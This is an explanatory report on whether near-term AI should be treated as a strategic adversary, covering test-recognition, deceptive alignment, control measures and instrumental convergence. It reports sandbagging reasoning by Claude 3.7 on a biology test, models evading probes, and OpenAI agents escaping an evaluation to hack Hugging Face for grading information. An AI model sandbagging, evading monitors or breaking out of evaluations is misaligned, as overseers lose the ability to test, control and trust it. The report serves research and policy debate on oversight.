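# Is it premature to treat near-term AI as a strategic adversary?

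## What it means to treat AI as a strategic adversary

A strategic adversary is an opponent that pursues aims contrary to yours, models your defences and changes its behaviour to get past them. A burglar who watches a house for a week before choosing a window is a strategic adversary in a way that a storm breaking the same window is not. Researchers have argued for more than a decade over whether AI safeguards should treat the AI as this kind of opponent. This report considers near-term AI, meaning the systems in use now and those likely in the next few years, before AI can do AI research without people.

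Those who think it is premature to treat AI as a strategic adversary would rely for now on good security, the capacity to recover from harm, and institutional safeguards such as audits, licences, liability, incident reporting and inspection. Some critics think AI systems already behave enough like opponents to need more than that. Others agree that no such opponent exists yet, but think defences take so long to build that the work has to start before one exists.

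Much of the dispute is about agents. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, defines agents as systems that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks and modify their environments, unlike a plain chatbot, which only returns text. An agent usually consists of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) and software that lets the model run programs, edit files or use the web. As of December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They work alone or in large teams. The leading laboratories also have stronger, unreleased models.

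### Accident, misuse and adversary

AI can do harm without any adversary at all. At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort harms by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because the remedy depends on it. In an accident, which they call a mistake, nobody intends the harm and the system does not know that its actions will cause it: an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance. In misuse a person intends the harm and uses the AI as a tool, as a hacker might against that same grid. In misalignment the AI system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not want. (They add structural risks, which arise from many people and systems interacting and which no single fix would have prevented.)

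The engineering differs depending on whether the problem is mistakes, misuse or misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan because they think standard safety practice, such as testing, works about as well on AI mistakes as on human error. For misuse, they want a red team to attack the system on the developer's behalf, with full knowledge of the defences to make up for the far greater effort a real attacker may put in. For misalignment, they borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider, with restricted access and constant monitoring.

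Their word "knowingly", though, covers even an "instinctive" bias left by training and harm the model doesn't try to hide. Many models that are misaligned in that sense are far from being strategic adversaries. A chatbot that flatters its users against its developer's wishes is misaligned, but it becomes an adversary, in the sense that matters for safeguards, only when its behaviour starts to work against the checks on flattery.

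Real cases also mix misalignment and misuse. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, out of the company. Reducing one risk can also increase the other. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), making a system less of an agent lowers the risk from misalignment but raises the risk from misuse, because it removes an obstacle to the misuser.

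Not everyone categorizes AI risks the same way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classifies loss of control as a "malfunction", alongside ordinary unreliability, as a summary by the policy institute IISD shows. Its many authors include people on both sides of this debate, and it is easier to agree on such a broad category than on whether a malfunction can be hostile.

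### Why an audit works on errors and fails on opponents

Suppose a firm holds 100,000 records and 2,000 of them contain a typing error. An auditor who checks a random 5%, or 5,000 records, should find about 100 errors. Chance will move that count by 20 or so in either direction, so the auditor's estimate of the error rate will nearly always be between 1.6% and 2.4%. Getting such a good estimate from a twentieth of the work depends on the errors not reacting to the audit.

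If a dishonest clerk produces the bad records and finds out in advance which records the auditor will draw, the clerk will keep those records clean, and the estimated error rate will drop to zero while the true rate stays at 2%. If the draw stays secret, the clerk can still write false entries that look right on inspection. A secret draw and a perfect inspection would make the estimate of the error rate sound, but that rate would still be a poor guide to the loss, because a clerk who chooses where the errors go can put the whole theft into a single record, which the audit will miss 19 times out of 20.

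Testing an AI model before release is an audit of this sort. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests before customers use it 10,000 times. The company initially puts even odds on the assistant being misaligned and aiming to write insecure code. It releases the assistant only if it passes every test. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code with a fixed 1% probability each time, independently, it would pass all the tests with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. Passing every test would then lower the odds of misalignment from 1:1 to less than 1 in 20,000.

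But the calculation depends entirely on the fixed rate. If the misaligned assistant can recognise a test and behaves well only then, aligned and misaligned assistants are both certain to pass, so by Bayes' rule a perfect record leaves the odds at 1:1. Another million tests would not help unless the assistant mistook some of them for real use.

Machines much simpler than AI have behaved differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and switched to a low-emission mode during them. Inspectors measured the test emissions accurately, but the cars emitted more in normal driving.

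Defenders can plan for an opponent that reacts. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) applies Stackelberg security games to the oversight of AI. In these games, a defender with too few inspectors to cover everything first commits to a policy, usually a partly random one. The attacker observes the policy and picks the best response, so the defender chooses the policy with that response in mind. This takes more work than inspecting a plain random sample, and the extra work helps little if the errors don't change in response to inspection. Much of the disagreement about near-term AI is over whether that work is worthwhile yet.

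### Five components, in degrees

A full strategic adversary needs all of the following:

- aims contrary to those of the people it faces;
- persistence, so that it still pursues those aims after time has passed and circumstances have changed;
- unity, so that many copies or agents act as one actor, whether through shared aims, communication or simply matching behaviour;
- a model of the defences, meaning some grasp of what people test, watch and restrict;
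- the capability to act on that model.

Kovařík and colleagues give a shorter list of prerequisites for scheming: misaligned objectives, strategic reasoning and situational awareness. Situational awareness is a system's understanding of its own training, testing and use, including whether it is currently being tested. These prerequisites correspond fairly well to aims, capability and a model of the defences. The list omits persistence and unity, which may hardly matter in a single staged test. But a plan that spans several sessions needs persistence, and one that involves thousands of copies also needs unity.

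Each of the five comes in degrees and can occur without the others. The Volkswagen software detected the test and behaved the same way in car after car without the cars communicating. But the aims were the manufacturer's, and the software could not have invented a new trick if regulators had changed the test.

Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment by Wilke and colleagues on digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs. The experimenters wanted to keep out organisms that replicated too fast, so they measured replication rates during particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast everywhere except in those episodes. Selection produced this result even though no organism had a plan or any picture of the experimenter. Kovařík and colleagues argue that, for the purposes of testing, it is enough that a system behaves as if it were reasoning strategically.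 The objection that an AI has no "real" desires is therefore not a sufficient reply. However, the organisms evolved a way past one particular check, and nothing suggests that it would have worked against a different one.

Claude 3.7, a language model from Anthropic, showed the opposite combination, with a fairly detailed understanding of the defences but an aim that did not last to the end of the exercise. It was given a biology test with documentation stating that a high score would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning, it worked out the correct answers and planned to submit some wrong ones. It then guessed that its ethical behaviour was being tested and submitted the correct answers.

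It is therefore more useful to ask which components of a strategic adversary a system has, how much of each, and which safeguards that combination defeats, than to ask whether AI "is" an adversary. A model that can spot tests could ruin an evaluation, but it could not run a coordinated campaign if it shares no aims with its other copies.

### Three meanings of "premature"

Critics who call it premature to treat near-term AI as a strategic adversary may be making any of three claims. They may mean that the description doesn't fit present systems, that it won't fit the systems of the next few years, or that acting on it today would waste effort or do damage. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a powerful general-purpose tool that people can keep under control, divide their own thesis in the same way. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute presents "AI is normal technology"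 as a description, a prediction and a prescription.

The description, the forecast and the policy question each need different evidence. Measurements of existing models help to assess the description. The forecast rests on trends and on theories of how training shapes behaviour. The policy question also depends on the cost of preparing and the lead time, which is how long people need to agree on, build and test a safeguard.

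Someone can believe, without contradiction, that no present system is a strategic adversary and that people should start building defences against one now. Shah and colleagues are close to this position. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which research on defences against severe harms has to begin before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would make those defences necessary. Someone can also expect hostile AI eventually but think that work on it today is pointless because nobody knows what to build.

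### Mars, jet engines and an asteroid

A view much like that last one made the charge famous. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, told the website Fusion that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars (the interview is available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots, from a guy actually working on artificial intelligence*). Ng saw no way that the software of the day could lead to anything malevolent, and thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He did not rule out evil AI in hundreds or thousands of years, but said it was "just so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that." *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he used the comparison again at a conference on 9 March 2016.

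Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has been the most persistent in replying to sceptics. In November 2016 he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered another sceptic, Oren Etzioni, who had surveyed AI researchers and found that most placed superintelligence more than 25 years away. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, they wrote that pointing to a long-term risk does not amount to calling it imminent. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later.

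Russell challenged Ng by name in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (October 2019). He argued that the right time to start worrying depends on both when the problem will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start preparing. He also thought the Mars comparison was misleading, because no one is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are spending heavily on more capable AI. He thought a closer analogy would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

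The second point seems stronger than the first, because astronomers in the asteroid story have already detected the asteroid, while Ng doubted whether anything was coming. Neither reply fully answers his practical objection. Szilard's insight shows that a confident "never" can be proved wrong overnight, but not that a physicist in 1932 could have designed a useful safeguard for a reactor.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a Turing Award winner, also made the practical objection, but he compared AI to early jet aviation. At a press event in Paris in June 2023, he likened questions about the safety of human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Engineers had not yet invented the turbojet, and they later made it extremely reliable. On 19 October 2023 he told the Financial Times that regulating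 leading AI models was like regulating the jet airline industry in 1925. He called the debate on existential risk "very premature" until someone had a design that could rival a cat at learning. He also went further than Ng on policy, arguing that early regulation of research was harmful because it would entrench the largest technology companies.

The jet comparison assumes that people make a technology safe by building it, watching it fail and fixing it. This approach has an excellent record with accidents, but it depends on people being able to find the failures they look for. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, came with software that hid their excess emissions during tests.

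A few weeks before the Financial Times interview, Russell had used aircraft for the opposite purpose. *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he asked the audience at a London technology festival in September 2023 whether they would board a plane that no one had ever tested. He wanted governments to ban certain behaviours, such as an AI system copying itself or breaking into other computers, to pull offending systems from the market, and to fine the developer 10% of annual revenue. Someone who takes the adversary seriously can still use institutional safeguards and ordinary legal tools like these.

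LeCun has not changed his mind since. In January 2026 the CFA Institute (2026), an association of investment professionals, reported that he still opposed regulating research, though not deployment, and complained that agents cannot predict the consequences of their actions. In April, at an event reported by Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". His 2023 remark that such models are "not capable of planning" looks hard to defend now that agents complete a day's software work. That progress does not answer his cat comparison, which set a standard for learning, because finishing long tasks does not test how efficiently a system learns.

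A newer version of the charge does not depend on dates. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue that even the best-known recent incidents are not evidence of rogue AI. On their account, a language model continues whatever plot its context has started, and cannot step back to question that plot or adopt it as its own. If they are right, anyone who expects language models to become adversaries in a few more years misunderstands what they are. They add in their subtitle that the systems "still pose risks."

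## The case that AI is a normal technology and resilience suffices

Archer and Suhendra argue from what a language model is, whereas Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue mostly from the companies that deploy it, the permissions those companies give it, the laws that apply to it and the defences it would have to get past. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies enormously without anyone having to treat them as opponents. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it is now, but they think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

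"AI as Normal Technology" presents its forecast as the median outcome and leaves out military AI. Both limits matter for safeguards, which people mostly build against outcomes worse than the median.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They think it is vague and beside the point to put animals, people and future AI on one scale of intelligence, with AI eventually far above everyone else, as discussions of superintelligence often do. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they expect improvements in AI to make the people who use it more powerful too.

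Narayanan and Kapoor restate the usual fear as a chain of causes: AI systems become more capable, capability brings them power, and enough power puts them beyond human control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, but want to keep it from turning into power by limiting what AI systems can access and decide. People who fear superintelligence tend to think such limits would fail against a capable enough system, so they focus instead on alignment, which aims to keep a powerful AI from acting against human interests.

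The distinction works well where power depends on other people's consent. A model that can plan a perfect company merger still can't carry one out, because a board, a bank and perhaps a regulator have to agree. It might persuade them, so the argument depends heavily on how persuasive AI can be. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They were unimpressed by a well-known study of AI persuasion because its subjects had so little at stake. Some only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others faced small costs, such as donating a £20 bonus to charity.

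Hacking is a harder case because a system that breaks into a computer gains power that nobody agreed to give it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, call cyberattack an urgent risk because its unusual properties let agents carry it out autonomously. This is consistent with their general method of identifying specific risks and defending against each. But it also means that in at least one domain, capability can turn into power fairly directly.

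### Slow diffusion into consequential work

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to build up over decades, because a new method has to pass through several stages before it affects much. Researchers invent the method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws then change around them. Electric dynamos barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories around production lines.

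Safety concerns slow adoption further in consequential work. In earlier research, Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. A sepsis warning tool from Epic, a medical software company, shows why caution makes sense. It seemed accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of its apparent accuracy in testing came from cases doctors had already recognized.

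Learning from experience is also slow when mistakes have serious consequences. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because developers could only widen the range of real driving conditions a little at a time.

This evidence is good for hospitals and roads but weaker for AI in general. The best-known adoption figures in "AI as Normal Technology" date from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

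A bigger gap is that slow diffusion only protects against harms that occur after customers adopt a product. A developer that gives an agent tools and a network connection during a test has given it some power before anyone adopts it. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in September 2026 that their original essay had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models.

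### Control without trust or constant approval

Narayanan and Kapoor point to many methods of controlling an AI system that fall between making the model trustworthy and letting it decide, and having a person approve everything it does. Engineers already use many of these methods on other systems, they note. They think the two extremes, which people often discuss as if they were the only options, have a limited role. Constant approval loses most of the benefit of automation, so the person either starts approving actions without checking them or loses out to a less careful competitor.

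A company can let an AI agent pay its suppliers without trusting the agent or approving every invoice. The agent gets only the access its job needs, which security engineers call "least privilege". It can read invoices and queue payments, but it can't open the payroll system or add a supplier. Payments wait a day before leaving the account so that someone can cancel them. If the daily total passes a set limit, a circuit breaker stops all payments until a person reviews them. Another program monitors for odd patterns, and an accountant audits a sample of the records each month. If the software malfunctions, a fail-safe blocks all payments.

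These controls would vary widely in effectiveness against an agent trying to steal. Least privilege limits the loss whatever the agent's motive, as long as the agent cannot change its own permissions. A circuit breaker is less reliable, because an agent that learns the limit can stay just below it. The one-day delay helps only if somebody recognises the bad payment in time. Narayanan and Kapoor take fail-safes and circuit breakers from system safety, which deals with accidents, and least privilege from cybersecurity, where engineers have always had to think about attackers. Their controls therefore already include defences against adversaries, even though they don't describe AI as one.

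They also propose some methods that are specific to AI, such as having simpler and more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected market forces to provide most of the pressure on companies to control their AI, with regulation filling the gaps, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, did better than its rivals. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. They contrast this with social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a given harm, and where companies arguably neglected safety for years.

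In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. This is a serious concession, because known controls don't protect anyone unless companies use them.

### Why they call catastrophic misalignment speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that everyday misalignment happens, such as when a chatbot produces toxic text. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, using "speculative" in a particular sense.

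Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero but further research could settle the question. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk in this sense. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already either on course to hit or not, so the 2% reflected the astronomers' lack of information, which further measurements resolved. Nuclear war isn't a speculative risk by this definition. An analyst who puts its chance in the next decade at 10% is mostly expressing uncertainty about events that haven't happened yet, and more observation is unlikely to remove that uncertainty.

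A speculative risk can therefore be worth taking seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty, and to prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They reject attempts to calculate the best policy from a probability of catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable basis for estimating AI risk.

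The comparison with YR4 seems only partly right, because the danger from misaligned AI depends on what people decide to build and an asteroid's orbit doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that some designs are more likely to go wrong, especially systems trained to maximise a single score over a long period. Some of the uncertainty, as with nuclear war, is therefore about what people will do, in this case developers over the next few years. An AI system, unlike an asteroid, may also behave differently when it is being studied.

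### Earning trust in stages

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument against catastrophic misalignment is that organisations would require an AI to perform reliably in less important work long before letting it make important decisions. They therefore think nobody would give enough power to the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do it. They imagine a robot that has to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

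The argument is convincing for systems that are literal-minded or clumsy, because their mistakes appear early and are easy to see. It also fits the evidence on why companies hesitate to automate important work. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) reports that his group tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability, which includes consistency and the ability to recover from failures, rose by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that for now an agent can be general-purpose, fully automated or deployed where the stakes are high, but not all three at once.

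Graduated trust does not screen out a system that behaves well only until it has enough power to do otherwise. Such a system only has to tell small stakes from large ones, which it could do even if it were bad at spotting artificial tests, because the organisation gives it new permissions with each promotion. Its good record in minor work would be genuine but would predict very little about its behaviour in major work.

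Even so, a long probation is a real obstacle to an imperfect deceiver. If it had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of giving itself away on each task, it would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 50,000 tasks undetected. Running thousands of copies helps the defender here, because a mistake by one copy is a reason to suspect all of them.

But this calculation depends on people noticing the mistake and understanding it. Agents that are still unreliable make many innocent errors, and one revealing act could easily pass for another. Developers also keep replacing their models, so a long good record may belong to one they no longer use.

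### Deception as an engineering problem

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this objection as "deceptive alignment", where a system appears aligned during evaluation or early use, then turns harmful once it has enough power. They accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. People who expect superintelligence treat this as a time bomb, since a superintelligent system could defeat any attempt to find out what it would really do. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and want developers to work on it before release and throughout deployment.

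Narayanan and Kapoor think the defender has several advantages. Developers can examine the internals of an AI system, which no employer can do with a dishonest employee. They can use AI to detect deception, so progress in AI also helps the defence. They can also add other protections in case detection fails. Narayanan and Kapoor note that how much examining the internals helps depends on how developers design the system and how much they invest in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

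Interpretability is not yet good enough for defenders to rely on it much. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, gathered nearly 200 people from laboratories, universities and governments in July 2026. Its report, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), lists several shortcomings of current tools. Some interpretations of a model's internals assume the wrong structure, and models can learn to evade probes, which are tools meant to detect signs of a particular behaviour inside a model. A model that can evade probes removes some of the advantage that Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to the defender.

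There is better evidence that AI can help with the work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built AI agents that each tried to correct one fault in a target model, such as deception or flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip, and used the results on safety benchmarks to improve it. Across ten kinds of fault, the best methods significantly reduced the problem while mostly preserving the model's general abilities. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours for the same task, did worse than the agents.

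This result supports the engineering view, but Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that public benchmarks already measure. They distinguish this work from tasks that are hard to supervise, where a human judge could miss an automated researcher's errors. A model that behaved well only when tested would score well on a deception benchmark, so the agents would have nothing to correct. Chen and colleagues also put the retrained models through longer conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. This is a harder test, but a model that behaves well only when tested could pass it too.

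The phrase "engineering problem" may also sound more reassuring than it should. Narayanan and Kapoor compare detecting deception to cybersecurity, an engineering field where the work never ends because attackers keep adapting.

### Putting the main defence downstream

Narayanan and Kapoor place most of their confidence in downstream defences, which are protections located where harm would occur rather than inside the AI model. They call for these defences to stop the harm if detection fails.

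Narayanan and Kapoor explain the idea with phishing, in which an attacker sends a fraudulent email to get into a company's systems. An attacker might use AI to find employees on social media and write each of them a personal message. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and a request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it is for marketing or for fraud. The whole plan is only in the attacker's software. They therefore expect model-level restrictions either to block legitimate uses or to fail against determined attackers. Email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training work regardless of who or what wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would likewise deal with the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons mainly by controlling the purchase of materials and screening orders.

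Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defences, once strengthened, to protect against misaligned AI. Their position is more compatible with the idea of a strategic adversary than it first appears, because it relies on more than accident prevention. Spam filters and network security developed over decades against human criminals, who have aims of their own, study defences and change tactics.

Relying on resilience looks reasonable when an AI attacks from outside by methods that people already use, but weaker when the agent works inside the organisation with legitimate access to the systems that the filters protect. Least privilege and monitoring then have to provide most of the protection. Resilience also depends on defences keeping pace with attacks. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that automated searches for software flaws tended to favour defenders, who can find and fix the flaws first.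 Google, for example, was already using language models in its tools for testing open-source software. By September 2026 they thought it plausible, though not certain, that more capable agents would upset the balance between attack and defence, and they called for urgent action.

They call the broader policy resilience, which means building the capacity, before any harm occurs, to limit damage from shocks and keep functioning. It includes many measures besides technical defences, such as incident reporting and support for a free press. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which would limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI and, they think, make society more fragile.

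### How the view changed between 2025 and 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) condensed the essay's argument five months later in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that a long causal chain connects a more capable AI to any effect on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. Many of the limits on an AI system's power also lie outside the system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design.

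*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* also contains their most confident claims about safety. Controlling AI without aligning it, they wrote, "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs. They did not expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI in a loop, to lead to superintelligence. Narayanan told the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly that if it ever arrived, it would follow the usual patterns of slow diffusion. But in a footnote to the guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

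Their best-known opponents, at the AI Futures Project, estimate in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that such a loop will start in 2 to 10 years. They expect the resulting models to be so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter.

The two camps partly disagree about which limits matter. Bottlenecks that delay the benefits of AI may not delay its harms. Narayanan regularly points out that medical treatments need clinical trials, often with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, however clever the AI that designed them. That is a strong reason to doubt that superintelligence would cure every disease in a few years, but it is much less relevant to attacks, because breaking into a computer doesn't require a clinical trial.

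In a July 2026 keynote at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, Narayanan defended the framework as correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, which he said recursive self-improvement, for example, could cause. This concession had been in a footnote in 2025 and was now part of his opening claim. He was still not very worried about recursive self-improvement, partly because the term covers so much. At one extreme, an AI tries many small changes to its successor and keeps those that work, which he compared to automated tuning methods that have existed for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the entire worldwide research community.

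Narayanan also argued in that talk that a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would itself be a catastrophe for human dignity and democratic government, even with perfectly aligned AI. Some people imagine such a future and hope that alignment will make it safe. He expects that preventing it will take policy, politics and a lot of hard work. In the 2025 essay, he and Kapoor had expected market forces to be the main reason people stayed in control.

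A run of incidents followed, which Kapoor and Narayanan discussed that September. In the most prominent one, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with security specialists that OpenAI had not protected itself adequately and that known methods would have prevented the break-in. But they no longer described control as easy. They called it "not a solved problem" and argued that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in it.

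They asked for research into new control methods, for usable tools based on existing ones, and for organisational changes so that companies adopt them. They also wanted AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They still think extra money would do more good in control than in alignment.

By November the two had founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change" and that existing institutions need serious reform. They now take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to measure progress towards it, although they don't think AI can yet do open-ended research. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central, alongside alignment and other measures.

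### Whether this is still ordinary resilience

Many of the tools are still ordinary. Access limits, liability, audits and network security all predate language models, and Narayanan and Kapoor have consistently argued for adapting such tools before inventing more exotic ones. But resilience always required more than an ordinary amount of work. Even in 2025, they cited the long-standing complaint that governments invest far too little in preventing pandemics and other large-scale risks, so a policy of resilience already meant building a good deal that did not exist.

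"Resilience" has also become too narrow a term. In the original essay it meant making harm less likely when a shock arrives and limiting the damage when something goes wrong. Much of what Kapoor and Narayanan asked for in September 2026 would act earlier, before harm could reach a bank or hospital. They want better restraints on agents inside the companies that build them, and standards for how those companies govern themselves. Some of these measures have to work against agents that look for ways around a restriction, as the OpenAI agents did. An engineer designing such a restraint has to anticipate what the agent will try next, whether or not anyone believes it has lasting aims of its own.

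The present position of Kapoor and colleagues is therefore better described as resilience plus a substantial programme of AI control. This brings them somewhat closer to people who want safeguards that would hold against an adversary. The remaining disagreement is mostly about capability itself. Kapoor and colleagues object to making a slowdown in AI progress the main way to keep society safe. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on every model being aligned or every developer being careful.

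## The case that current systems are neither one agent nor driven by stable goals

Kapoor and colleagues could keep most of their safeguards even if an AI turned out to have goals of its own. Other sceptics think that "adversary" misdescribes language models. An adversary needs lasting aims and enough unity to act on them, and these sceptics doubt that language models have either. They are answering an older argument that a capable AI will come into conflict with people almost regardless of what its designers ask it to do.

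### Why almost any goal might set an AI against people

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most highly capable AI systems would share a few "basic drives", such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom developed the idea into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not care about anything people care about. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

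Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reviews the usual candidates for instrumental goals, which would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. The most obvious is self-preservation, because a robot can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off. Another is protecting the final goal itself. A paperclip maximizer would try to prevent anyone from rewiring it to minimize paperclips, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. Resources, information and open options are also useful for nearly any goal. An AI that reasoned this way would have aims contrary to its operators' even if nobody had given it those aims, and it would keep them for as long as it kept its final goal.

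The argument that AI systems will seek power is weakest where it moves from power being useful to an AI to the AI pursuing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI with several goals might hold back in the same way. The argument for catastrophe also requires an AI to seek enough power to disempower humanity, and Thorstad adds that an agent that seeks some power may seek far less than that.

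Thorstad sets such a high threshold because he is examining arguments about existential risk. An agent can defeat a safeguard without coming close to that threshold. An agent that copies a password to help it finish a job has taken a little power against its operator's wishes, and any access control that relied on the agent not trying to bypass it has failed.

How much the thesis predicts is also in dispute. In the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly selected desires would do. He found some biases, including one towards choices that leave more choices open later, but concluded that the odds of such an agent favouring its own survival are no better than even. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes this conclusion and replies that an agent which persists in any goal has some incentive against human override,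 whatever the spread of possible goals. But it concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what the agent will do.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the instrumental convergence thesis but still finds its predictive use limited. We often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they give unless we know its final goals. For example, either a fortune or a well-equipped laboratory might give an agent more power, depending on its goals. The thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Most near-term systems don't have that chance, so the thesis is a weaker guide to them than to the superintelligent machines Bostrom had in mind.

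### Whether capable agents must become coherent

Instrumental convergence applies only to agents that pursue goals fairly consistently. Omohundro also gave a reason to expect that capable agents would. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader can charge it a penny for each swap to something it prefers, and after three swaps the agent has what it started with and is three pennies poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. A capable agent would presumably avoid such losses, so many writers on AI safety concluded that it would maximise expected utility, meaning that it would choose as if it scored every outcome numerically, weighted each score by its probability and took the option with the highest total.

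*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) examines the theorems cited for this conclusion and finds that none establishes it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, but it does not involve losses. The complete class theorem connects expected utility with avoiding self-defeating strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

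Thornley's main target is completeness. An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might neither prefer one nor be indifferent, which Thornley calls a preferential gap. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg, but it may well not do so.

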